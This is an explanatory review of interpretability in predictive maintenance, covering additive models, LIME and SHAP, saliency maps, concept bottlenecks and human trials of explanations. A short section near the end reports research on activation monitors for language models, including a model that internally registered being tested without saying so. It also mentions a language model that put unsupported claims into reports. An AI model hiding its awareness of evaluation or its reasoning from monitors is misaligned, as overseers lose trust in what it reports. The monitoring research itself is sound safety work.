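Many of the best combinations in the study used fewer than 20 features, probably because most tasks had only a handful of classes to tell apart. For the hydraulic valve, four features were enough, and the researchers traced them to the moment in the signal when the valve switches, so an engineer can check whether they make sense. To get a comparable account of the network, they covered parts of the signal and measured how the network's output changed. The network consistently relied on a similar region of the signal,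 although the exact peak could shift with the size of the cover. The researchers used the simpler method's findings to choose a suitable size, but they could not determine which features within that region mattered.

However, features that software selects are not expert-designed. In *Semantic Feature Segmentation for Interpretable Predictive Maintenance in Complex Systems*, Mastriani, Costa and colleagues (2026) had experts group measurements by their operational meaning, such as delays, backlogs, network connections and memory use. The experts processed each group differently, for example by converting running totals into rates. Measurements without a clear meaning went into a separate group. The monitored system was a cluster of database servers rather than a vibrating machine, but operators of both have to find the cause of an alarm.

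The team measured log-loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what actually happened. The meaningful groups scored 0.155, the remaining measurements 0.202 and all the measurements together 0.200. Principal components, which are weighted sums that an algorithm picks and people can't readily interpret, scored 0.163. The differences between the meaningful groups, the full set and the principal components were not statistically significant. Mastriani and colleagues took this as a sign that grouping by meaning preserves the useful information. The evidence is weak because they logged only eight faults, five of them within three minutes, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The predictions were also poor, with an AUROC of only about 55% to 63% even for the meaningful groups.

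### A perfect score at a dairy

Accuracy figures also depend on where the labels came from. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* fits its additive model to 1,287 vibration records from a rotary valve in a pilot dairy plant. The model and boosted trees both classified all 258 test records correctly, while a linear support vector machine misclassified one.

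No one had inspected the valve to say which records showed a fault. Instead, the researchers combined the RMS values along three axes into an overall magnitude:

magnitude = √(RMSx² + RMSy² + RMSz²).

They labelled a record anomalous if the magnitude was 0.5 or less, then gave the models the same magnitude as a feature. The models only had to learn that threshold, and one line of code comparing the magnitude with 0.5 would have classified every record correctly.

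The additive model's curve for the magnitude shows this. Values below about 0.5 push the score towards "anomalous" and higher values push it towards "normal". A step at such a round number would give an engineer good reason to ask who chose it. The direction is also odd, because it treats weak vibration in a valve as a sign of an anomaly. The researchers reasoned that a running rotor always vibrates, so a low reading departs from normal operation. But two clustering methods that did not use the labels picked out rare records with strong vibration instead, and their groups barely matched the labels.

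A buyer who saw only the boosted trees' score of 100% might be suspicious but would not know why it was so high. The researchers had written the rule themselves, and they state that it explains the scores. The study therefore shows that a readable curve can expose a circular label, although the researchers already knew about this one. The curves were also an imperfect guide to the rule, because the model gave a lot of weight to vibration along one axis, which the rule never used by itself. That axis supplied 54% of the squared magnitude on average, so the two features were correlated, and the training method divided the credit between them.

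The records all came from one position in one plant, and the random split put records from the same session in both the training and test sets. The result therefore does not show how accurate the monitor would be on another valve, or whether it can detect wear.

### How plants can justify readable features

Because accuracy is so uncertain, the industrial case for readable features depends heavily on how useful they are after an alarm. In the dairy study's two examples, a crew that sees a peak at a bearing's fault frequency knows to replace the bearing at the next planned stop, and a crew that sees a sign of imbalance knows to balance the machine. If they know which bearing is failing, they can also order the part before they stop production.

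A black box can also locate a fault. The network that Vieira and colleagues trained assigns a separate label to each type of fault, and in the Case Western data each sensor sits beside one bearing. The distinction between inner and outer ring hardly matters for ordering parts, because the crew will replace the whole bearing. The need to locate a fault is therefore a better reason to use separate labels and well-placed sensors than to use an interpretable model. Readable features do let the crew check the location against a new speed reading before ordering an expensive bearing.

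Not every readable feature allows that. The dairy's sensor analysed about 0.3 seconds of vibration at a time, which gives steps of 3.3 Hz in the spectrum, too coarse to separate the slow rotor's frequencies. Its RMS values could show that the valve was vibrating differently, but not which part to replace. The plant still used the system's information to keep the valve in service a few months past its usual yearly replacement. The study recommends showing each alert with its explanation so that an operator can confirm it, and keeping the replacement schedule as a fail-safe until someone has validated the monitor.

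Plants also need to recognise alarms caused by harmless changes in operation. A pump under a heavier load may shake harder without being damaged. If an additive model shows that only RMS has risen, with no peak at any fault rate, the engineer can check the load before opening the pump. *SPECTRA* (Sharma and Bhowmik, 2026) describes the same problem in bridges and other structures, where temperature, wind and traffic alter the vibration. In a study of the Z24 bridge, such effects changed the vibration at least as much as damage did.

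Their remedy puts engineering knowledge into a physical model of the healthy structure as well as into the features. The model predicts how the structure should vibrate, and can allow for the effect of temperature on its stiffness. The monitor raises an alarm only if the following conditions all hold:

1. The measured vibration differs from the prediction by more than a set limit.
2. The features also look unusual compared with healthy records.
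3. Both remain true for several windows of signal in a row.

When a harmless change raises no alarm, an engineer can see which condition it failed to meet. The method waits for several windows before raising an alarm, and this delay matters little for slow corrosion but could matter a lot for a bearing about to seize. In seven simulations, the method detected all six kinds of structural change and raised no lasting alarm when only the operating conditions changed. Such a method has an advantage in simulations because the researchers know exactly how the healthy structure behaves. A maintenance team would have to model the healthy structure from drawings and measurements, and any error in the model could look like damage.

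## Other ways to get an explanation

Engineers have alternatives to building an interpretable model from expert-designed features. They can explain a black box's output after training it, build a neural network that must base its decisions on concepts people know, or have a language model write new features for a simpler classifier. The standard for all three is what the operator in the earlier bearing example could do. She could see how much each feature added to the alarm score, discount a reading she knew was wrong, and work out how much of the score remained.

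### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known post hoc methods, give each feature a number that describes its part in one output. LIME, which dates from 2016, approximates the black box near a single case. To explain a bearing alarm, the software makes perhaps 1,000 slightly altered copies of the bearing's readings, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The slopes of the linear model are the explanation. A slope of 12 on the fault-frequency amplitude would mean that, near this reading, one more standard deviation of amplitude raises the predicted probability of a fault by about 12 percentage points. The slope may be quite different further away, and how far "near" extends depends on a setting in the software.

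SHAP, from 2017, starts from the gap between the output for this case and the average output, and divides it among the features. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose an invented black box uses only fault-frequency amplitude and RMS. The software fixes some features at this bearing's readings, fills in the others from many other bearings, and averages the outputs:

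| Fixed at this bearing's readings | Average probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Amplitude only | 40% |
| RMS only | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

If the software fixes amplitude first, amplitude adds 30 points and RMS then adds 40. If it fixes RMS first, RMS adds 10 points and amplitude then adds 60. SHAP averages the two orders, so amplitude gets (30 + 60)/2 = 45 points and RMS gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25. Together they make 70 points, the gap between 10% and 80%. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the software samples some of the orders or uses a shortcut designed for the type of model.

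The result looks like the table of contributions from an additive model, but the operator cannot use it in the same way. If she learns that the speed sensor is faulty and the amplitude therefore meaningless, subtracting its 45 points leaves 35%, but the black box's average output with only the RMS known is 20%. The subtraction fails because the two features reinforce each other in this model, and SHAP has split their joint effect between them. If the middle rows of the table had read 55% and 35%, the SHAP values would have been the same and the subtraction would have been correct. She cannot tell from the two SHAP values which kind of model she has, so she needs software that reruns the black box without the amplitude.

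### Can a post hoc explanation be faithful?

Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the black box computes would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust any of the explanations.

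This argument proves less than it seems to, because a statement can be true of a model while leaving out almost everything about it. For example, the software can check the statement "With an amplitude of 1.0 there would have been no alarm" by running the model once. The software also has both the black box's output and the explanation's output for every case, so it can withhold an explanation that points to a healthy bearing when the black box has raised an alarm.

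Her other argument is harder to answer. Two models can agree on every output and still rely on different features, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal the difference. Her example is an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists fitted a linear model to imitate the program, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only those two features. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations.

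LIME and SHAP have some protection against crediting an input the model ignores, because they run the black box on altered inputs. If a bearing monitor uses only sensor B and ignores sensor A, changing A's reading alone leaves the output unchanged, so A gets no credit. But if the two sensors have always agreed, a record with 4.0 on A and 0 on B has never occurred. When a model uses both sensors, SHAP divides the credit partly according to the model's behaviour on such records, where training did not constrain it and nobody has tested it.

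Rudin would rather call these accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than "explanations." The new name would help an operator, because "Bearings with readings like these usually score high" fairly describes what the system gives her and is a reason to check the bearing.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

How much a summary of this sort conveys is a question for experiment. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, start from the idea that anyone with a true account of how a model works should be able to predict its output from that account alone. For SHAP, their procedure is:

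1. Train a black box on 75% of the data and compute SHAP values for cases in that portion.
2. For each feature, plot its SHAP values against its readings, average them within 20 bins and join the averages into a curve.
3. For each case in the remaining 25%, read the height of every curve at that case's readings and add the heights to a constant.

They treat LIME in the same way, after multiplying each slope by the reading's distance from the average. They also test two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows the average output when one feature is set to a given value in every record, which can create impossible records. Accumulated local effects avoid most of these by building a similar curve from small steps. They add the curves together without fitting weights, so a good score has to come from the explanation rather than a second round of learning.

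The experiment covered 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Selbæk and Hammer repeated each combination on 20 random splits. They measured how well each rebuilt predictor foresaw the real outcomes and how much of the variation in the black box's own output it reproduced. The AUROC figures apply only to datasets with two classes:

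| Predictor | AUROC on real outcomes | Share of black box's variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 91.7% | |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 90.0% | |
| SHAP curves | 89.5% | 79.8% |
| Partial dependence curves | 89.0% | 70.2% |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 88.3% | |
| Accumulated local effects | 87.0% | 71.3% |
| LIME curves | 84.5% | 54.0% |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin but does not settle the debate. The black box is 1.7 points more accurate than the additive model, and its SHAP curves convey almost as much about the outcome as the additive model does. A user who chooses the black box with SHAP would therefore gain accuracy and lose little of the explanation.

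The right-hand column is less encouraging, because the SHAP curves miss a fifth of the variation in the black box's output. A predictor can rank cases nearly as well as the black box overall and still disagree with it about many of them, and an operator needs to know about the particular alarm she is handling. The curves also miss interactions between features, which are the main reason the black box outperforms the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer point out that no sum of single-feature curves can express these interactions. In an extreme case, a model's output is the product of two independent features that each average zero. If one feature is fixed at any value, the output averaged over the other is zero, so both curves are flat even though the two features determine the output completely. The explanation is therefore likely to be weakest on the cases that justify having a black box.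 The additive model is wrong more often, but its curves show everything it computes.

Correlated features make these explanations less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive summary of a model. They estimate that correlation reduces the fit by 1% to 2% at the levels typical of tabular data, which agrees with their simulations at a correlation of 0.3. Their real datasets suggest a larger loss. When they let the software rescale each curve to fit the black box better, the partial dependence figure rose from 70.2% to 80.5%, and the SHAP figure from 79.8% to 82.3%. They had also dropped one real dataset because the partial dependence curves reproduced one of its models so badly that it dominated every average. They admit that this removed the clearest natural example of the failure their theory predicts.

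The test would also have missed ProPublica's mistake. If sensors A and B always agree, moving all the credit from B's curve to A's does not change the rebuilt predictions. A high score means that the explanation carries a lot of information about the output, but it may still name the wrong features. An operator with a loose sensor has to know which features the model used.

Other quality scores can mislead buyers too. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and recorded how often each of six measures gave the intact version the better score. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, about as often as the best of the established measures. Two common measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged version the better score about two times in three. Both favor explanations that concentrate on a few features, and random noise can produce that concentration. The second method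 can have faults too. When a model predicts a number, LIME's standard software stores two copies of its weights with opposite signs, and a programmer who reads the more obvious copy gets every effect backwards. Selbæk and Hammer noticed this during development, but a maintenance crew might not. This is a small example of Rudin's complaint that an engineer with a black box and an explanation has two models to troubleshoot.

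### Maps of what a vibration network responds to

A network that takes in a whole spectrum has thousands of inputs, so engineers usually explain its output with a map that highlights the influential regions. Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph are practically identical. The objection has less force for a vibration spectrum, where a location has a physical meaning. For example, a highlight at the outer ring's impact rate is hard to interpret as anything except evidence of outer-ring damage.

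In *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis*, Lu, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested a mapping method called Grad-CAM on envelope spectra from the Paderborn bearings. Grad-CAM weights the patterns in the network's last filtering layer by how strongly each affects the score for the diagnosed class. For one bearing with outer-ring damage, the spectrum had high peaks at 3.05, 6.10 and 9.15 times the shaft speed, which are the theoretical impact rate and its multiples. The software then searched the training data for recordings with similar maps, so that an engineer could compare the new case with known ones. The four recordings it retrieved showed the same pattern.

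The result for an inner-ring fault was less clear. The map for the test recording was strong near 4.9 times the shaft speed, the rate theory predicts for this fault, but the maps of the four most similar training recordings were very weak there. Lu and colleagues got more plausible matches by comparing maps only in narrow bands around the expected rates. That makes the explanation easier to believe partly because it discards whatever does not fit the theory. If the network were relying on something unrelated to damage, an engineer would have needed the discarded part of the map to see it.

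The concern is practical because the data included only two bearings per class, and Lu and colleagues divided short segments of the recordings between training and test sets. The network's 98.4% accuracy may therefore be inflated by the same leakage that affected many other bearing results. The maps do capture something that affects the network's accuracy. Retraining without the 40% of training recordings whose maps were most similar to those of the test data reduced accuracy to about 93%, compared with 99% after removing 40% at random. But a network that had learned to recognise individual bearings could show the same drop.

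A map also has no correct value to compare it with, so someone has to judge by eye whether it looks right. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and proposes a network that estimates the rate of impacts in hertz along with the type of fault. An engineer can check this estimate against the rate from the bearing formula. The estimates were off by about 6 Hz on average, and the extra output did not measurably reduce accuracy. Wrong diagnoses tended to have a larger gap between the two rates, and using the gap to detect them gave an AUROC of 97.0% on one dataset and 87.1% on another.

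The network's ordinary confidence score did better at spotting wrong diagnoses, at 98.3% and 96.9%, although the gap in hertz still helped to separate right from wrong among high-confidence diagnoses. The network also may not be measuring the rate. Each Paderborn segment lasts 16 milliseconds, and at the speed in question a pit in the outer ring causes an impact about every 13 milliseconds, so a segment contains only one or two. The network might instead recognise the type of fault and output the rate that usually goes with it, in which case the check would only repeat the diagnosis. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues stretched or compressed many of the training signals and adjusted the target rate to match. On recordings made at three different speeds, the network's error was about a third smaller than that of the best fixed guess for each type of fault, so it does more than look up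 a usual rate, though perhaps not much more.

Even an accurate estimate of the impact rate would not be the reason for the diagnosis. The network uses the same internal features to compute the fault type and the impact rate, but it computes them separately, so the diagnosis would stay the same if an engineer corrected the rate.

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues described the concept bottleneck model in 2020. A neural network uses the raw input to predict a list of concepts that people have named, and a second model, often just a weighted sum, computes the class from the concept scores alone. In their medical example, the model predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs. Accuracy on this task and on a bird identification task was competitive with that of ordinary networks.

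Training requires examples in which someone has labelled every concept as well as the class. Engineers can train the two stages separately, with the second learning from the true concept labels, or in sequence, with the second learning from the scores that the first one produces. They can also train both together by minimising

(error on the class) + λ · (error on the concepts),

where a larger λ keeps the concept scores closer to their labels.

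The operator can then correct a concept. Suppose an invented bearing monitor has two concepts, "impacts at the outer-ring rate" and "more vibration than the load explains", and its second stage computes

score = −3 + 5 · (outer-ring impacts) + 1 · (unexplained vibration).

With concept scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the probability of a fault is 82%. If the operator finds no peak at the outer-ring rate in the envelope spectrum, she can set the first concept to 0, which lowers the probability to 8%. The SHAP values did not allow this kind of correction. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy improved significantly when people corrected concepts this way.

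She cannot see how the network arrived at 0.8, so she needs another way to check each concept. With a bearing she can check the peak herself, but that also means an engineer could have calculated its height from a formula without the network. The design is more useful where specialists can recognise something but cannot write down a rule for it, such as a bone spur on an X-ray. It also requires experts to label the concepts in each example instead of designing features.

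Concept scores can also carry information that their names do not suggest. Researchers call this leakage, though it is different from data leakage between training and test sets. For example, a monitor might have "impacts at the outer-ring rate" as its only concept, although some bearings in the training data have damaged inner rings. With joint training, the network can lower its classification error by giving healthy bearings a score of 0, bearings with inner-ring damage 0.2 and those with outer-ring damage 1. Every concept score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the second stage can catch both types of fault by raising an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.1.

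An operator who sees a score of 0.2 will take it for a slight suspicion of outer-ring damage. If she then finds no outer-ring peak in the spectrum and correctly sets the concept to 0, she silences a true alarm, because the score encoded something else.

Training the two stages in sequence reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, because the first stage's scores still vary with details of the input that the second stage can use. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage removes most of this extra information. In this example, however, rounding would also remove the only trace of inner-ring damage, and the monitor would miss every such fault. It is better to add the missing concept, but an expert must first notice that it is missing. A sharp fall in accuracy after rounding is a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete.

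### Features written by language models

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can now do some of the work of designing features. A typical system runs a loop:

1. Engineers give the language model a description of the task and of each column in the data.
2. It writes code for a new feature, with a sentence on why the feature might help.
3. The system computes the feature, retrains the classifier and measures the change in accuracy on held-out data.
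4. It keeps the feature if accuracy has improved, reports the result to the language model and asks for another.

In 2023 Hollmann, Müller and Hutter tested an early system of this type, CAAFE, on 14 datasets. It improved accuracy on 11 of them and raised the average AUROC from 79.8% to 82.2%. Language models have become much more capable since then, so these results are probably a poor guide to what they can add today.

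Some of the gain from any such loop can be due to chance. If a system tries 200 useless features and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, it will keep about ten. The risk is greatest when faults are rare, because one or two extra detections can then look like progress. Engineers need a final test on data the loop has never used, which for bearings means data from different bearings.

Operators can understand some features that no expert designed, but not others. Hamilton and Ali's (2025) review, *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, separates health indicators with a direct physical meaning, such as RMS and kurtosis, from "virtual" ones that fuse several signals into one number. A language model can generate either kind. For example, it might generate RMS divided by the square of the shaft speed. An analyst would recognise the idea immediately, because the force from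 an unbalanced rotor grows with the square of its speed, so the ratio shows whether the machine is shaking harder than its speed would explain. The model might also generate the logarithm of kurtosis multiplied by the bearing temperature and the hours since the last service, which could improve the test score just as much without meaning anything to anyone.

In both cases the code is a complete and exact account of how the software calculates the feature, which is an advantage over LIME, SHAP and learned concepts. The accompanying sentence is less dependable, because the language model writes a plausible reason before anyone knows whether the feature works. The test in step 3 measures only accuracy, so a feature can pass with a false reason attached. An expert can review the features that pass and discard those without a sensible physical meaning. Reviewing ten features takes far less time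 than inventing them, so this is the most promising alternative for a plant that wants an interpretable model but lacks the resources to build one by hand. The plant would still have to show the features to its own crew, as it would with features from a human expert.

Language models can also turn text into features, for example by reading a mechanic's notes and recording whether they mention unusual noise. The operator can understand "noise reported: yes" and check it against the notes, although the language model that produced it is a black box.

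A more ambitious use is an agent, a language model that can call up data and run tools by itself. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for process plants after interviews with analysts in northern Sweden. The monitors already in use there rely on expert-designed features, such as the strength of vibration at a bearing's fault frequencies, and on thresholds set by analysts. They detect most faults, but understandable features have evidently not been enough to make their alarms useful. Fewer than 20% of the alarms are considered informative, and faulty cables and sensors cause many of the false ones.

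The agent searches past recordings, analysts' comments and work orders, arranged by machine and sensor position. An analyst can ask which bearing faults have worsened since last week, or look for earlier cases that resemble a new alarm. Löwenmark and colleagues evaluated preliminary results with the help of one experienced analyst, and these suggest that the agent gives useful support in handling alarms. This kind of explanation differs from the others because it does not show how the classifier reached its score. But a work order showing that the same sensor cable failed last spring may give the analyst the information she most wants, and she can read the order herself.

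That benefit depends on the agent reporting the records accurately. Chen and colleagues had a language model write maintenance reports from their network's outputs and counted how many reports contained claims the outputs did not support. Even with detailed instructions not to make such claims, the model included them in 10% to 12% of reports. Further training on about 500 examples reduced the share to 2%. If a report links each statement to its record, the operator can follow the links and catch some of the remaining errors.

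### Monitors that watch AI models

AI developers have begun to monitor the internal activity of language models, for which experts have no list of features to start from. This activity consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the model computes as it works, and nothing like the bearing formula predicts what they should be when something is wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into text with two networks. One writes a description of an activation, the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention it in its output,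 and other methods supported the finding. The training does not explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so a description could in principle help the second network in ways that a human reader would misunderstand, much like a leaking concept score. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic wants monitors that inspect activations directly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors.

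## Whether people catch more errors when they can follow the model

An explanation helps an operator only if it leads her to act on more true alarms or dismiss more false ones. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses the term disuse for rejecting correct advice and misuse for accepting incorrect advice. An explanation that simply makes people agree with a monitor more often will reduce disuse but increase misuse, so an experiment has to measure both.

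In most experiments, all participants use the same black box, and half also get an explanation. To test the argument for interpretable models, researchers would have to compare a black box with a model that people can follow, and few have done so.

### The same predictions, with and without the weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers used a linear model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions were the same except for one apartment near the end, so any difference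 in behaviour had to come from how the team presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through 12 more, and a comparison group had no model. For each of the 12, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were meant to make the model err. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the team invented, had three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both apartments too high.

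People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its output, which confirms that they could follow it. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box did to theirs, although they reported more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Staying closer would have reduced their errors, because the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

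People who could see the model's weights estimated the price of the three-bathroom apartment less accurately. Their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those of people with the black box, and both groups estimated higher prices than people who had no model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced the same pattern.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights overloaded participants with information, so they failed to notice that the apartment was odd. They tested this on 800 more people by warning half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The people who were warned moved further from the model's price, and those among them who saw the weights no longer did significantly worse than the others. Overload also fits the results for the readable eight-feature model in the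 first two experiments. That version gave people the most to read, and they predicted the model's output and estimated prices less accurately than people with any of the other three versions.

Anchoring, the pull of a number already in view, may have contributed to the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. Participants in the first two experiments could see their guess of the model's output while they estimated the price. People who understood the model had guessed its inflated price more accurately, so the number they saw was further from a sensible price. In another experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared.

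A monitoring team can easily copy the warning, because software can check whether a reading lies outside the range of the training data and display the warning next to the alarm. This works for a black box as well as for an additive model. Asking the operator for an independent judgement first is harder, since she usually learns about the problem from the alarm, but she could still look at the raw spectrum before opening the list of feature contributions.

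The participants were members of the public who priced apartments for a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 and had nothing at stake if they were wrong. A vibration analyst working with three familiar features may not feel overloaded. But these experiments do better than almost any others at isolating the effect of being able to follow a model, and they found no evidence that it helps people catch the model's mistakes.

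### Why people go along with a wrong output

People often accept a computer's wrong answer even when it comes without an explanation. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

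*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a widespread concern that clinicians will defer to a black-box system they cannot question, especially when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. If so, an explanation should help by giving them something to question.

But people can also assume that a system is competent because it gives an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, who were more likely to accept a model's recommendation when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates unwarranted trust in the advice.

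In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial that tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a known flaw. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. For some cases they saw a reasonably accurate model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For others they saw ratings from a model the team had deliberately biased, for example by training it to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which regions of the X-ray had influenced the model.

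| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a further loss of nearly three points to a gain of about seven.

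Some of the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features of the image, such as low bone density, which is common in old age. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area lay over bone, realise that the model was picking up the patient's age, and conclude that its pneumonia rating was worthless. According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. An additive model with age among its features would have displayed a line such as "age 80 or over: +2.1", which is much easier to interpret. The trial did not include such a model, so its results are stronger evidence against heatmaps as a safeguard than against readable features.

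Too many alarms can produce the opposite error. *Deciding with the machine* describes a nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient who seems stable. After weeks of false alerts, she dismisses it by reflex without opening the explanation, so it cannot change her mind. The same article describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged it, and without an alarm he gets no explanation to read.

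### When the explanation points at something to check

The best results come from tasks in which operators can compare the explanation with the object they are inspecting. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. Each worker inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and saw a neural network's quality score for each board. Half the workers also saw a heatmap of where the network suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one.

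| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory network would have caught 92.9% of the defective boards by itself. Workers who saw only its score caught 82%, so they were approving boards that the network had correctly flagged. Workers who also saw the heatmap avoided this loss, and the heatmap helped them catch the network's mistakes. A worker who sees a bright patch over an empty socket can quickly confirm that a component is missing. Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmap did not slow them down.

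The radiologists, by contrast, agreed with the AI more often when they had heatmaps, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their balanced accuracy rose because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, but they did not get better at telling its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

Other studies of specialists found smaller effects. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing understandable features. Its system explained each diagnosis using the characteristics dermatologists use to tell a melanoma from a mole, and marked where on the skin it had found them. The average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a gain of less than half an image out of the 16 each judged. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse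 and 22 stayed the same. They all saw the explanations when they judged the same images a second time, so some of the gain may have come from having seen the images before.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing an AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the regions that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not statistically significant.

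A black box can also help its users by reporting how sure it is. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a trial in which 30 pharmacists checked mock prescriptions with AI advice that was wrong 21% of the time. Half also saw the AI's confidence in its advice. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports that bad advice made pharmacists who saw only a verdict less accurate, while showing the AI's confidence protected against advice to approve a wrongly filled prescription. The evidence is slight, with 15 people in each group, but it suggests that a black box can provide some of the protection people hope to get from interpretability.

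### Average effects, and the importance of feedback

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments in which people assigned cases to classes. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which means a typical person with explanations does better than about 54% of people without them. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with the lowest. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no advice, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that listed each feature's influence, showed similar past cases, or described what would have changed the output.

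Results for clinicians are just as mixed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Researchers scripted the advice in 12 of the 45 studies, and only two took place in real clinical settings, so nearly all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in an experiment and had no other clinical duties at the time.

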